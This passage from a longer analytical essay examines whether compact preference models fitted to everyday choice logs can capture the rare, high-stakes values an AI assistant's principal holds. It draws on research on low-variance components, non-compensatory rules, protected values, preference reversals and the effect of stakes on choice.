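The problem becomes easy once the modeller knows which four questions are about blood. The expected number of people who get all four wrong by chance is 0.02, so four or five people who do so would stand out.

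### Small variance and large importance

Statisticians have long known that a component with little variance can matter a great deal. A common regression method replaces a large set of measurements with their principal components and uses only the largest to predict an outcome. Several textbooks and papers recommended choosing the components by variance alone. Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, called this a misconception and gave four counterexamples.

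The clearest example is predicting the height of the cloud base. The measurements include air temperature and dewpoint, the temperature at which the air would be saturated with water vapour. The two tend to rise and fall together, so nearly all of their variation lies in their sum. But cloud height depends on humidity, which depends on the difference between them. Jolliffe tested this on data from Cardiff Airport for 1966 to 1973, with sea temperature as a third measurement. The component that roughly matched the difference had 0.4% of the variance but was "easily the most important predictor".

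The other three examples came from published studies. In a study of when the monsoon begins, the smallest of ten components accounted for less than 1% of the variance but was the third most important predictor. In a chemical engineering study, a useful component accounted for 0.06% of the variance.

The same thing could easily happen with purchases. Price and quality usually rise together, so the largest component in a shopping log would run from cheap, low-quality items to expensive, high-quality ones. If Carla looks for bargains, her choices depend on the small component, the difference between quality and price.

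In the extreme case, all the components are statistically independent and the outcome depends only on the ones the modeller dropped. The kept components then contain no information about the outcome, and no method that uses only them can predict it better than the best constant guess.

A high figure for variance explained does not rule this out, because variance depends on the units. Suppose a log has two independent components, distance and danger, with equal variance when distance is in kilometres. Switching to metres multiplies the variance of distance by a million, so distance now explains 99.9999% of the total. If Ben's choice depends only on danger, a model that keeps only distance retains 99.9999% of the variance but does not help predict his choice. Modellers usually avoid this problem by rescaling every column to the same variance, but this treats all the columns as equally important.

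This mathematical result partly assumes its conclusion, since it starts with an outcome that depends only on the dropped components. It proves that total failure is possible but doesn't show how often it happens. Jolliffe thought that important small components might be "rather common in practice", but four examples picked because they make the point can't show how common they are.

There is also reason to expect the large components to be useful most of the time. *On Principal Components and Regression* (Artemiou and Li, 2009) gives a probabilistic explanation for the observation that outcomes are often highly correlated with the leading components, even though the method that finds those components never uses the outcome. *On principal components regression with Hilbertian predictors* (Jones and Artemiou, 2018) extends this explanation to more general kinds of data.

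A component's correlation with the outcome is proportional to its standard deviation times the weight that links it to the outcome. Suppose the weights are independent draws from the same bell curve, unrelated to the components' variances. A component with 100 times the variance of another has 10 times the standard deviation, and it will be the better predictor about 94% of the time.

This seems like a reasonable starting point for everyday choices. It would be misplaced for high-stakes ones if more important factors tended to account for less of the variance, and they may well do so, because people go to some trouble to keep grave choices rare. Ben avoids restaurants that cook with peanuts because peanuts could kill him, so the more serious his allergy is, the less often it will show up in his log.

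### Giving grave cases more weight

An obvious remedy is to count the high-stakes choices more than once. If a modeller counts each of Ben's peanut choices 100 times, they make up about 9% of the weighted log, and the allergy's variance rises from 0.4 to 33. The allergy then accounts for 72% of the total variance, and no sensible truncation would drop it.

This remedy has a limit because variance measures distance from the average, and extra weight also moves the average. However heavily the modeller weights the cases, something recorded as worth S units can contribute a variance of at most S²/4. If the allergy were recorded in the log as worth only 5 units, its variance could not exceed 6.25, and it would never overtake price.

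The larger difficulty is that the modeller has to know which cases are high-stakes. Much of this is general knowledge, so a person or a capable language model could go through a log and mark anything to do with surgery, inheritance or allergies. It is harder to mark a choice that is high-stakes only for one principal, such as a choice about birthday cake, which looks trivial but is a religious matter for Anna.

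Some methods try to avoid needing such labels by giving more weight to the cases the model reproduces worst. This would fail in the table of 1,000 people, because the main factor predicts about 67 of an ordinary person's answers incorrectly, give or take 8, and about 70 for the five who disagree about blood. The extra weight would go mostly to people who answered carelessly.

Another option is to ignore variance and choose the components that lead to the least harmful mistakes, which requires a measure of how harmful each kind of mistake is. Jolliffe prefers to check every component against the outcome before dropping it, which requires examples of the outcome. Anna's log contains neither a measure of the harm from a wrong answer on the admission form nor any earlier form to check against.

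### Who bears the loss

Some evidence on how losses from compression are distributed comes from image recognition. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) studied pruning, which sets a share of a neural network's weights to zero. Pruning differs from dropping factors from a table, but it raises the same question of where the losses fall, because pruned networks have nearly the same overall accuracy as full ones. The researchers trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested whether each class had gained or lost accuracy relative to the average.

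| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

At 50% pruning, overall accuracy fell by less than one point, but accuracy on 170 classes shifted significantly. Some of these classes did better than average, though the losses were larger than the gains, so the small overall drop was concentrated in a minority of classes. At the 5% significance level the researchers used, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass the test by chance. The result at 30% pruning is therefore unremarkable, and perhaps 120 of the shifts at 50% are real.

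Hooker and colleagues also looked at individual images on which the pruned and full networks typically disagreed. They asked 85 people to describe a sample of these images and a sample of others. Of the images affected by pruning, 44% required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. But 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. Pruning had therefore removed both real distinctions and errors in the data, the mixture one would expect in the residual of a preference table. The networks are old and small by today's standards, so the exact numbers probably do not carry over to current models, but the method of checking each class separately still applies.

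Recommender systems are closer to the case of preferences, because many of them fill in a table of people and items with a low-rank approximation. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) analyse such a system with two groups of users who like completely different things. They prove that, over a range of cut-offs, the approximation removes exactly the minority's preferences, because these are independent of the majority's and have the smallest singular values.

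Suppose 900 readers each give a score of 1 to the same 50 popular books, 100 other readers each give a score of 1 to the same 10 niche books, and all other scores are 0. The majority's factor has a singular value of √45,000, or about 212, and the minority's has √1,000, or about 32. A model that keeps only the larger factor explains 98% of the sum of the squared scores, but it predicts a score of 0 for every book for the 100 minority readers. In the model that Fedorova and colleagues analyse, such a system recommends popular items to people who prefer niche ones.

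A personal model for Anna would have this problem if its shared factors came from other people's choices. Fitting her own weights would not restore a factor that truncation had removed. The 1% threshold that Vodrahalli and colleagues used has a similar effect.

Fedorova and colleagues mainly study whether users can counteract the effects of truncation. If enough majority users deliberately engage with a niche item, they can push the minority's singular value above the cut-off, and the minority starts getting good recommendations. If they engage with it too much, the system may mistake them for members of the minority.

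The researchers tried this on data from Goodreads, a site where people list and review books. Their baseline recommender mostly suggested popular books to readers with other tastes. They then simulated a campaign in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books also added niche books and authors to their histories. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and the overall accuracy barely changed. This shows how little the overall accuracy depends on how well the recommender serves a minority. The test cannot confirm the theorem's mechanism, because the recommender was a fine-tuned language model and did not truncate a table.

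### When dropping components improves a model

The part that truncation drops is often mostly noise, and keeping it makes predictions worse. Suppose something worth S units comes up n times in a log, and each observation has noise with a standard deviation of s. Dropping it causes a squared error of S² each time it comes up, while keeping it causes one of about s²/n, because the model has to estimate its worth from n noisy observations. Dropping it is therefore better whenever S is smaller than s/√n.

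With 10 observations and a noise of 5 units, the threshold is 1.6 units. Ben's allergy, at 20 units, is far above that and worth keeping. If he also has hundreds of small quirks worth 1 unit each, a model that estimates them all will do worse than one that leaves them out. A rule based on variance would drop the allergy along with the quirks, because it depends on how much each contributes to the total, not on how well the data can measure it.

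Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found a case in which truncation helped. Language models transform text using large tables of numbers called weight matrices. The researchers used SVD to replace a single weight matrix with a low-rank version, without further training. On a set of factual questions, the accuracy of the model GPT-J rose from 13.1% to 24.0%.

Truncation helped most on facts that appeared least often in the training data. To find out why, the researchers ran the model with only the small components of the matrix. It gave either a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue, or a common word such as "the". They suggest that the small components were interfering with the correct answer in the large ones. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) describes the same pattern, in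 which the full model often predicts a generic word and the truncated one gives the right answer.

This is evidence against the idea that rare knowledge always sits in the small components. But the headline number alone makes the case for truncation look stronger than it is, because the benefit depended on choosing the right matrix. Truncating late layers helped, while truncating early ones made the model worse. Sharma and colleagues chose the layer and the amount of truncation by testing many combinations on a fifth of the questions, then measured accuracy on the rest. On another set of questions, GPT-J's accuracy did not improve (19.6% before and 19.5% after). Truncation also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, its original task.

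To truncate Anna's model in this way, someone would need a set of high-stakes questions with known answers to test which components helped. That set would be more valuable than the truncation. With only everyday choices to test on, the same search would pick the components that best predicted choices such as which groceries to buy.

The evidence that seems most favourable to compact models comes from the internal activations of a language model trained to follow human preferences. *Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) compared a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, with its tuned version. As both models processed the same text, Chaudhury copied the tuned model's activations at one layer into the untuned model, which made the untuned model favour the answers that people had preferred. Chaudhury then used SVD to reduce the copied activations to four components. According to the paper's text, these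 held about 15% of the variance but had about the same effect as the full activations (161.6 compared with 160.3).

If that is right, a handful of directions is enough to produce most of the effect of preference training, at least in this model. But it is also a reason not to judge components by their variance, because the other 85% of the variance made almost no difference to the preferred answers. Keeping enough components to explain 95% of the variance would have kept much that did not matter. Judging by variance can also discard something important, as when someone predicting cloud height uses only the largest component and drops the part that matters.

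The 15% figure is uncertain, however. A table in the same paper gives a "variance ratio" of 0.986 for the four components. If this means that they hold 98.6% of the variance, then the effect and the variance were in the same components, and the result no longer shows that the two can be separate. The experiment also used only one pair of models and 80 pairs of answers, and it measured the average effect. A preference that mattered in one prompt out of 1,000 would have had about an 8% chance of coming up even once.

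## Whether the model combines considerations as the person does

A model can include every factor that matters to a person and still combine them by the wrong rule. Most compact value models are compensatory, so enough comfort can always make up for a lack of safety. People often use non-compensatory rules instead. They first reject every flat above a certain rent, or every surgeon with a poor safety record, and then compare the rest. Step 3 of the inference depends on this difference not mattering when the stakes are high.

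### A safety floor

Dev rents cars when he travels. Each car has a rating out of 10 for safety and another for comfort. He rejects any car with a safety rating below 4 and takes the most comfortable of the rest. His assistant doesn't know this rule and predicts his choices by adding the two ratings.

| Car A (safety, comfort) | Car B (safety, comfort) | Dev takes | Sum for A and B | Model predicts |
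|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 7 | 3, 4 | A | 15 and 7 | A |
| 6, 4 | 9, 7 | B | 10 and 16 | B |
| 7, 8 | 6, 5 | A | 15 and 11 | A |
| 9, 4 | 5, 9 | B | 13 and 14 | B |
| 5, 3 | 2, 9 | A | 8 and 11 | B |

The model fails only in the last row, where it picks a car that Dev considers too dangerous. Giving safety more weight does not solve the problem, because no weight gets both of the last two rows right. If each point of safety counts w times as much as a point of comfort, the last row requires 5w + 3 > 2w + 9, so w must be above 2. The row before it requires 9w + 4 < 5w + 9, so w must be below 1.25.

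How much this matters depends on which cars are on offer. Suppose ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 10, Dev chooses between random pairs, and we ignore pairs in which he would reject both cars. The best possible weighted sum then predicts his choices with the following accuracy.

| Safety and comfort across cars | Accuracy of the best weighted sum |
|---|---|
| Always rise together | 100% |
| Unrelated | 86% |
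| Each point of comfort costs a point of safety | 57% |

When safety and comfort always rise together, any positive weights predict Dev's choices perfectly, so his choices don't show which weights to use. If the assistant then chooses among cars where the more comfortable ones are less safe, it will be right 57% of the time if it happened to give safety more weight, and 43% if it gave comfort more. In the second case, it will pick the unsafe car every time there is one.

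### Why weighted sums fit almost anything

The best evidence for weighted sums comes from research on expert judgement. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviewed this research, which had repeatedly found that a weighted sum of a few measurements predicted outcomes better than trained people did. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had also tried deliberately crude weights. They put all the measurements on the same scale and made each count in the right direction, but chose the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each study. They also tried equal weights. The table gives correlations with the true outcome, where 1 is perfect.

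| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | .33 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | .37 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Later ratings of students by faculty | .19 | .39 | .48 | .54 |
| Values of ellipses | .84 | .84 | .97 | .97 |

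The last row is the most relevant to step 3. The experimenters set each ellipse's value with the formula ij + jk + ik, where i is its size, j its eccentricity and k its greyness. Every term is a product of two features, so the effect of size depends entirely on the other two. A plain sum of the three features still correlated .97 with the true values.

Dawes explains that a weighted sum works well when more of each feature always predicts a higher outcome, whatever the values of the other features. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, he notes that modellers often code or recode the predictors to meet this condition. Dev's rule meets it too, since he never rejects a car for being too safe or too comfortable.

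This is a strong argument for compact models. If having the right considerations matters more than the formula for combining them, an assistant can get most choices right without knowing how its principal thinks. It might even be more consistent than the principal. Dawes and some of the researchers he cites had argued that a weighted sum fitted to a judge's decisions captures the judge's policy without the lapses. But a sum fitted to Dev's choices would remove his safety floor along with his lapses, because both look like exceptions to the general pattern.

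### Wrong models with high correlations

A high correlation is weak evidence that a model combines considerations correctly. In *The Devil Rides Again*, Birnbaum (1973) constructed two error-free data sets that correlated more highly with the predictions of the wrong kind of model than with those of the right one.

One set might represent a clinician's ratings of neuroticism, based on two test scores. The ratings follow a multiplicative rule exactly:

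rating = 30 + (first score − 6) × (4 − second score)

A weighted sum correlated .930 with these ratings. The multiplicative model that researchers were using at the time correlated .899, because it depends on both scores having their zero points in the right place. In the other set, which might represent ratings of jobs, the two considerations added up on a logarithmic scale. There the multiplicative model correlated .998 with the ratings and the weighted sum .933.

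In the clinical example, the weighted sum makes a serious error by getting the direction of the second score's effect wrong for patients with a high first score. When the first score is 1, raising the second from 1 to 3 raises the rating from 15 to 25, but when the first score is 8, the same change lowers the rating from 36 to 32. The best-fitting sum adds 1.5 for each point of the second score in both cases.

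Birnbaum recommends looking at the pattern of errors instead of the overall correlation. Ratings based on two scores can be plotted against one score, with a separate line for each level of the other. If the considerations simply add up, the lines are parallel. In the clinical data, they cross. In 1977 Norman Anderson and James Shanteau criticised supporting a model with a high correlation but no such test, and called this "weak inference".

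The test needs ratings for all the combinations, including unusual ones. Birnbaum points out that leaving out certain combinations can make a seriously wrong model look good and make the model impossible to check. A log of everyday choices routinely leaves out combinations. If rental companies rarely offer Dev a dangerous but comfortable car, the log has few cases that would expose the error.

Louviere and Meyer (2012), in *Formal Choice Models of Informal Choices*, show how easily a modeller could mistake strict rules for a weighing of features. They invented 15 pizza customers, each with a rule such as "say yes if price is low and crust is thin". Each customer judged all 16 combinations of two brands, two prices, two crusts and two numbers of toppings. A single weighted model, fitted to everyone's answers, explained 73% of the variation in how many customers accepted each pizza. Its weights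 looked sensible, and Louviere and Meyer expect that many analysts would have stopped there. But the model's errors were clearly related to the pizzas' features, even after the researchers added all the interactions between pairs of features.

The individual customers were harder to fit than the group. One accepted a pizza only if it had the right brand, price and crust. A weighted sum explained 43% of the variation in that customer's answers, and adding interactions between pairs of attributes raised this to 86%. In this design, a weighted sum explains 67% of the variation when the rule has two conditions and 27% when it has four. An assistant serves one person, so a good fit to the average of many people may be weak evidence of how well it has captured that person's rule.

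### When considerations conflict

Dawes notes that weights matter little as long as the considerations are not negatively correlated. Take one model that scores options as X + 2Y and another that scores them as 2X + Y. If X and Y have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the correlation between the models' scores is

(4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

When X and Y are uncorrelated, the correlation between the two models' scores is .80, the figure Dawes gives. When the correlation between X and Y (ρ) is .5, the scores' correlation rises to .93, and the choice of model makes little difference. When ρ is −.8, the scores are uncorrelated. When ρ is −.9, the scores' correlation is −.36, so the models tend to rank options in opposite orders.

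McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that negative correlations between considerations are normal in real decisions. People can easily reject an option that is worse than another in every way. Among the options that remain, gaining on one consideration means losing on another. In one set of cars, for example, the correlation between quality and a low price was −.87 among the eight left after the inferior ones were removed. McClelland estimates that correlations between −.7 and −1 are typical when there are two considerations.

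Suppose a person gives one consideration a weight of .75 and another .25, while a model weights them equally. If the considerations are uncorrelated, the model explains about 80% of the variation in the person's evaluations. In one of McClelland's typical cases, where the correlation between the considerations is −.93, it explains 12.4%. McClelland studied wrong weights, but Dev's example shows that conflict between considerations also reveals wrong rules for combining them.

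When the Denver police needed a new bullet, policymakers could not agree how to weight stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders, so the researchers advising them weighted the three equally. Dawes presents the outcome as a success, because the chosen bullet had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to injure people. A bullet that is better on both counts would beat the old one whatever the weights. Dawes adds in a footnote that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet. Choosing among those eight required a trade-off, and McClelland reports a correlation of −.98 between stopping power and a low risk of injury or death.

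Johnson and Meyer (1984), in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, studied how people chose apartments from sets of different sizes. They expected a compensatory model to predict less accurately when people used non-compensatory rules. The model's weights changed with the size of the set, as expected, but they did not find the drop in accuracy. *When Choice Models Fail* (Johnson, Meyer and Ghose, 1989) identified negatively correlated considerations as the setting in which compensatory models predict poorly. Louviere and Meyer say that simple weighted models are often good enough for prediction, with the same exception.

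People may also change their rule when considerations conflict. *Correlation Conflict and Choice* (1993) predicts that they will then look at more information and make more trade-offs. If so, a weighted sum could describe their difficult choices better than their easy ones. This is plausible for someone who sets a price limit to save time when looking for a flat, and who would reconsider it if every flat within the limit were terrible. It is less plausible for someone who holds a limit on principle.

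An assistant can create this problem by narrowing the options before it chooses. If it searches 500 cars, removes every car that is worse than another in every way and chooses from the remaining eight, the considerations will conflict far more among those eight than among the 500. A model that had done well on ordinary pairs of cars could be much less reliable for the final choice.

### Values that people refuse to trade

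Protected values are the extreme case of a non-compensatory rule. Dev might lower his safety floor if the only other way home were a three-day walk, but someone with a protected value says that nothing would make them compromise it. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca proposed in 1997 that such values come from rules about what a person may do rather than judgements of how bad an outcome is. This would explain why, in their experiments, people with protected values often considered a small violation as wrong as a large one and cared especially about whether they themselves took part in it.

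Suppose the assistant gives an infinite penalty to any outcome in which Anna receives blood. It could then never book her a taxi, because every ride carries a tiny chance of a crash and an emergency transfusion. But Anna takes taxis without worrying about this, which is consistent if her rule is against *consenting* to blood. In that case, the model should represent her rule as a constraint on ticking the box, which wouldn't affect her travel.

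Asking people to put a price on a protected value can offend them. In an experiment published in 2000, Philip Tetlock and colleagues had people judge a hospital administrator who was choosing between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. Tetlock calls this kind of choice a taboo trade-off. Participants thought less of an administrator who saved the boy after long deliberation than of one who did so at once. When the choice was between the lives of two children, they thought more of an administrator who deliberated for longer. An assistant that tried to learn Anna's weights by asking how much money she would want for accepting red cells might anger her and fail to get a useful number.

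However, many people are less absolute than they say. Baron and Leshner found in 2000 that people often gave up a value they had called protected when the probability and amount of harm were small compared with the benefit. Some also changed their minds when asked to think of counterexamples. Politicians and companies take advantage of this when they describe a taboo trade-off as a choice between two lives, and the same people may then accept it. (The next section covers how wording and stakes can shift ordinary weights.)

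Treating a firm refusal as only a strong preference could lead the assistant to tick the box, while treating every "never" as final could stop it from doing things that the principal would accept after a moment's thought. A record of Anna's everyday choices cannot show which kind of "never" she means, because it would be the same either way.

### Finding the rule

A small model can represent a floor. Suppose Dev's assistant scores each car by its comfort and subtracts 11 points if its safety rating is below 4. Comfort adds at most 10 points, so a car below the floor always scores lower than one that meets it, and the model reproduces all of Dev's choices. The model still adds two numbers, but one of them is now a penalty for missing the floor instead of the safety rating itself.

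Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, developed a general method for learning such rules. Their model first transforms each feature and then adds up the results. The probability of choosing option x over option y is

P(x over y) = σ( Σᵢ [hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(yᵢ)] )

σ turns a difference in score into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Each function hᵢ can be a straight line, as in a weighted sum, or it can have steps or level off. In the model, one feature can also change how another counts.

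The researchers tested the new model on people's judgements about which of two patients should receive a kidney, fitting it separately to each of 55 participants. In one study, patients differed in how many dependants they had, how many years of life a transplant would give them, how much they drank, and how many crimes they had committed. According to the model, participant P4 mostly cared whether a patient had any dependants, and considered the years of life gained only if the patient had none.

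An ordinary weighted model (logistic regression) missed both patterns but was nearly as accurate, predicting 76% of P4's choices against the new model's 78%. On average, both models predicted 90% of choices in this study, and in the other study the new model predicted 90% and the weighted model 89%. But the two models can recommend different patients. If two patients each have one child and differ only in how long they would live after a transplant, the weighted model favours the one who would gain more years, while P4 barely considers the difference.

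Cousins and colleagues also created five artificial decision-makers with known rules. One gave patients a point for gaining more years than the other patient, a point for having dependants and a point for having waited more than six years, with some random noise. The new model recovered the steps and was 76% accurate, compared with 74% for the weighted model. Across all five decision-makers, the new model was 89% accurate and the weighted model 85%. These results suggest that average accuracy is a poor test of whether a model has found someone's rule. However, the researchers had not yet tested whether people recognise the learned rules as their own, and they assumed that every feature always counts in the same direction.

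Another method is to look for rules in a simple model's errors. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2020), Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths used data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided which of two groups a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Individual answers are noisy, so many of a simple model's largest errors are unpredictable choices. The researchers therefore trained a flexible machine-learning model on the same data and looked at cases where the two models disagreed, since a better model could have avoided those errors. From these cases they added moral principles to the simple model, such as principles for when the groups differ in age or sex, and its predictions improved.

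This uses the flexible model to find the pattern and the simple one to express it in a form that people can check. But the Moral Machine had collected about 40 million decisions, while Anna's log has only 10,000, none of them about blood. Pooling many people's data would help with rules they share, but less with one that only Anna follows.

### Whether simple forms transfer better

A more flexible model also needs more data. Dawes reports that a regression needs about 15 to 20 observations per predictor before its fitted weights predict better than equal weights. For a model with 10 factors, that is 150 to 200 observations. Adding an interaction for every pair of factors raises the number of weights to 55, which by the same rule of thumb requires 825 to 1,100 observations.

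Simple models can also have an advantage in new settings. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues compared how well standard economic models and flexible machine-learning algorithms predicted the guaranteed amount of money that people would consider as good as a given lottery. The algorithms did better when the test data came from the same setting as the training data, such as the same group of people or kind of lottery, but the economic models did better when the setting changed. This is encouraging for compact models, since predicting rare choices from everyday ones is also a change of setting.

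Flexible models transfer badly partly because they can learn temporary patterns. Louviere and Meyer describe how people judge unfamiliar products by comparing them with the most similar one they know. Suppose each product has two features rated from 1 to 6 and its true value is their sum, so the best product is worth 12. Someone who has tried only middling products might compare the best one with a product worth 8, judge them 30% similar, and rely mostly on a general expectation of 6.5. They would then value the best product at 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 6.5, or about 7. A flexible model would learn this underestimate as an interaction between the features, although the underestimate would fade as the person gained experience. A plain sum would fit the person's current choices worse but might predict later ones better.

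But Andrews and colleagues tested models that economists had developed over decades to describe how people treat risk, so the models' structure already reflected knowledge about the new settings. The equivalent for Dev is a model that scores cars on comfort and penalizes those below the safety floor, which should transfer to any city. The plain sum of safety and comfort has no such structure. It transfers well to cities where the safer cars are also more comfortable, but badly to cities where the more comfortable cars are less safe.

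A flexible model would be the better choice if Dev had often been offered dangerous but comfortable cars, because his refusals would show the lowest safety rating he accepts. If he has never been offered one, neither model can learn that minimum from his choices. The assistant could instead ask him whether he would refuse any car below a certain safety rating. His answer may not be exact, but it would tell the assistant something about his rule that thousands of ordinary rentals do not.

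## Whether everyday weights carry over to high stakes

A model could include everything Dev cares about, combine it exactly as he does, and still fail because its weights are wrong for the choice at hand. Step 4 of the inference assumes that weights estimated from everyday choices also apply when much is at stake. This assumption may not hold, because people often construct a preference while answering instead of reporting a fixed one, so a weight estimated in one setting may not exist in another.

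### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The best-known evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered students pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. One bet in each pair had a high chance of a small prize, and the other a low chance of a large one.

In the first experiment, 173 students saw six pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. If both answers came from the same value, students should have put the higher price on the bet they had picked. Instead, 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had picked the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, which makes carelessness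 an unlikely explanation. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either, since they rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4 and the average was about 3 whether or not they later reversed it.

In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, people gave weight to different features when choosing than when pricing. The number who chose the safe bet depended heavily on how much more the long shot could lose (a correlation of .82) and not on how much larger its prize was (−.03). The size of the prize affected prices (.55), but the size of the loss made no difference to which bet people priced higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point.

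Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed a student who had chosen the safe bet below three times out of three.

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Possible loss | Prices he named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 11 in 36 (31%) | 1,600 points | 150 points | 500, 650, 550 |
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 (97%) | 400 points | 100 points | 400, 400, 400 |

Suppose a modeller ignores the losses and scores each bet with two weights:

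score = w × prize + v × percentage chance of winning

The safe bet's prize is 1,200 points smaller, and its chance of winning is 66.7 percentage points higher. The student's choices therefore imply that one percentage point is worth more than 1,200 / 66.7 = 18 points of prize. His average prices, 567 and 400, give w = 0.30 and v = 2.9, which makes a percentage point worth about 10 points of prize. No single pair of weights fits both his choices and his prices. Adding factors would not help, because any model that gives each bet one fixed score ranks the same bet first in both tasks.

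An assistant that took both his bids and his choices at face value could keep trading until he had no points left. It could buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and sell that for 400. He would lose 150 points each round. When the interviewer asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

These students had little at stake, so Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the test in a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). The 44 players, including seven dealers, gambled with their own money. They chose the safe bet 229 times and later put a higher price on the long shot in 185 of those cases (81%). The opposite reversal occurred in 10% of cases. The researchers concluded that the source of the bias was "cognitive, not motivational". But no player used chips worth more than 25 cents, though chips worth up to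 $5 were available, and nobody won or lost more than $84.

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), describes how economists tried to eliminate preference reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible objections to the earlier experiments and designed a study to address them, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers got the same result with larger payoffs, and with the money on the desk in front of the participant. Reversals also occur without gambling. In one experiment, 74% of people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, but 75% put a higher price on the later payment.

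Two teams eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This partly supports the compact model, because Anna gets plenty of repetition and feedback when she buys groceries, and her everyday weights may well have settled. But she will probably have her operation only once, so she is unlikely to get the same practice at that choice.

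### Weights that depend on the kind of answer

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), turned these findings into a general model. A simple version for an option with two features, x and y, is

score = α_m x + β_m y

where m is the method of answering, such as choosing between two options or naming a number. Each method has its own weights. Choosing gives extra weight to the feature that people consider more important, which the researchers call the prominence effect.

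In one of their problems, a road-safety programme would reduce annual deaths to 500 and cost $55 million, while a cheaper one would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. About two thirds of participants chose the first. Other participants saw the same problem with one figure missing and supplied the figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only about 4% of their answers implied a preference for the first. The first programme saves 70 more lives for $43 million more, so it is better for anyone who values a life at more than about $610,000. Most participants who chose between the programmes seemed to value a life at more than that, while most who supplied a figure seemed to value it at less.

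This matters for an assistant because most logs record choices from a list, while many serious decisions require a number. Suppose Carla's assistant has learned from her choices between rental flats and now has to decide how much to offer for a house. Even if Carla cares about the same features in both cases, the assistant has learned her choosing weights, and she would use pricing weights to decide on an offer.

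### What larger stakes change

In 2002 Charles Holt and Susan Laury tested whether people's attitude to risk depends on the amount at stake. Participants made ten choices between a steady lottery that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. In each choice, both lotteries had the same chance of the higher payment, which rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the tenth. Someone who cares only about the average payoff takes the steady lottery four times and then switches to the risky one. Holt and Laury then multiplied all the payments by 20, 50 or 90. The table gives the average number of steady choices.

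| Payments | Real money | Imaginary money |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2 | – |
| × 20 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| × 50 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| × 90 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

Holt and Laury found that people became more cautious as real payments grew, while increasing imaginary payments had little effect. Fewer than 20 people played for real money at each of the two largest payment scales. Critics pointed out that everyone had played for small amounts first, but Holt and Laury later used separate groups and still found that larger payments made people more cautious.

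A common compact model of risk has a single parameter r and values a payment of x dollars at x^(1−r). Multiplying every payment by 90 multiplies every value by 90^(1−r), so the model predicts the same choices at both scales. Five steady choices imply that r is between 0.15 and 0.41, and seven imply that it is between 0.68 and 0.97. A model fitted to the small lotteries would therefore predict that people offered the large ones prefer a 70% chance of $346.50, with $9 otherwise, to a 70% chance of $180, with $144 otherwise. A typical participant at that scale preferred the second lottery.

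In Holt and Laury's real-money data, the shift is regular enough for a compact model to capture with one more parameter. The formula they fitted behaves like the simple model with r ≈ 0.3 for payments of about $2 and with r ≈ 1.2 for payments of about $180. But the extra parameter makes almost no difference to choices about a few dollars, so estimating it accurately required data from the high stakes themselves.

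Higher stakes may make people more careful without making their choices a much better guide to what they want. In a study published in 2023, Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that tend to produce well-known errors, and some of the students could earn more than a month's income. The large payments made students spend 40% longer on the problems, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. The problems measured judgement rather than preference, but one of the errors was anchoring, in which people start from a number and adjust too little. Lichtenstein and Slovic use anchoring to explain the high prices for long shots, so large stakes would probably not remove that bias either.

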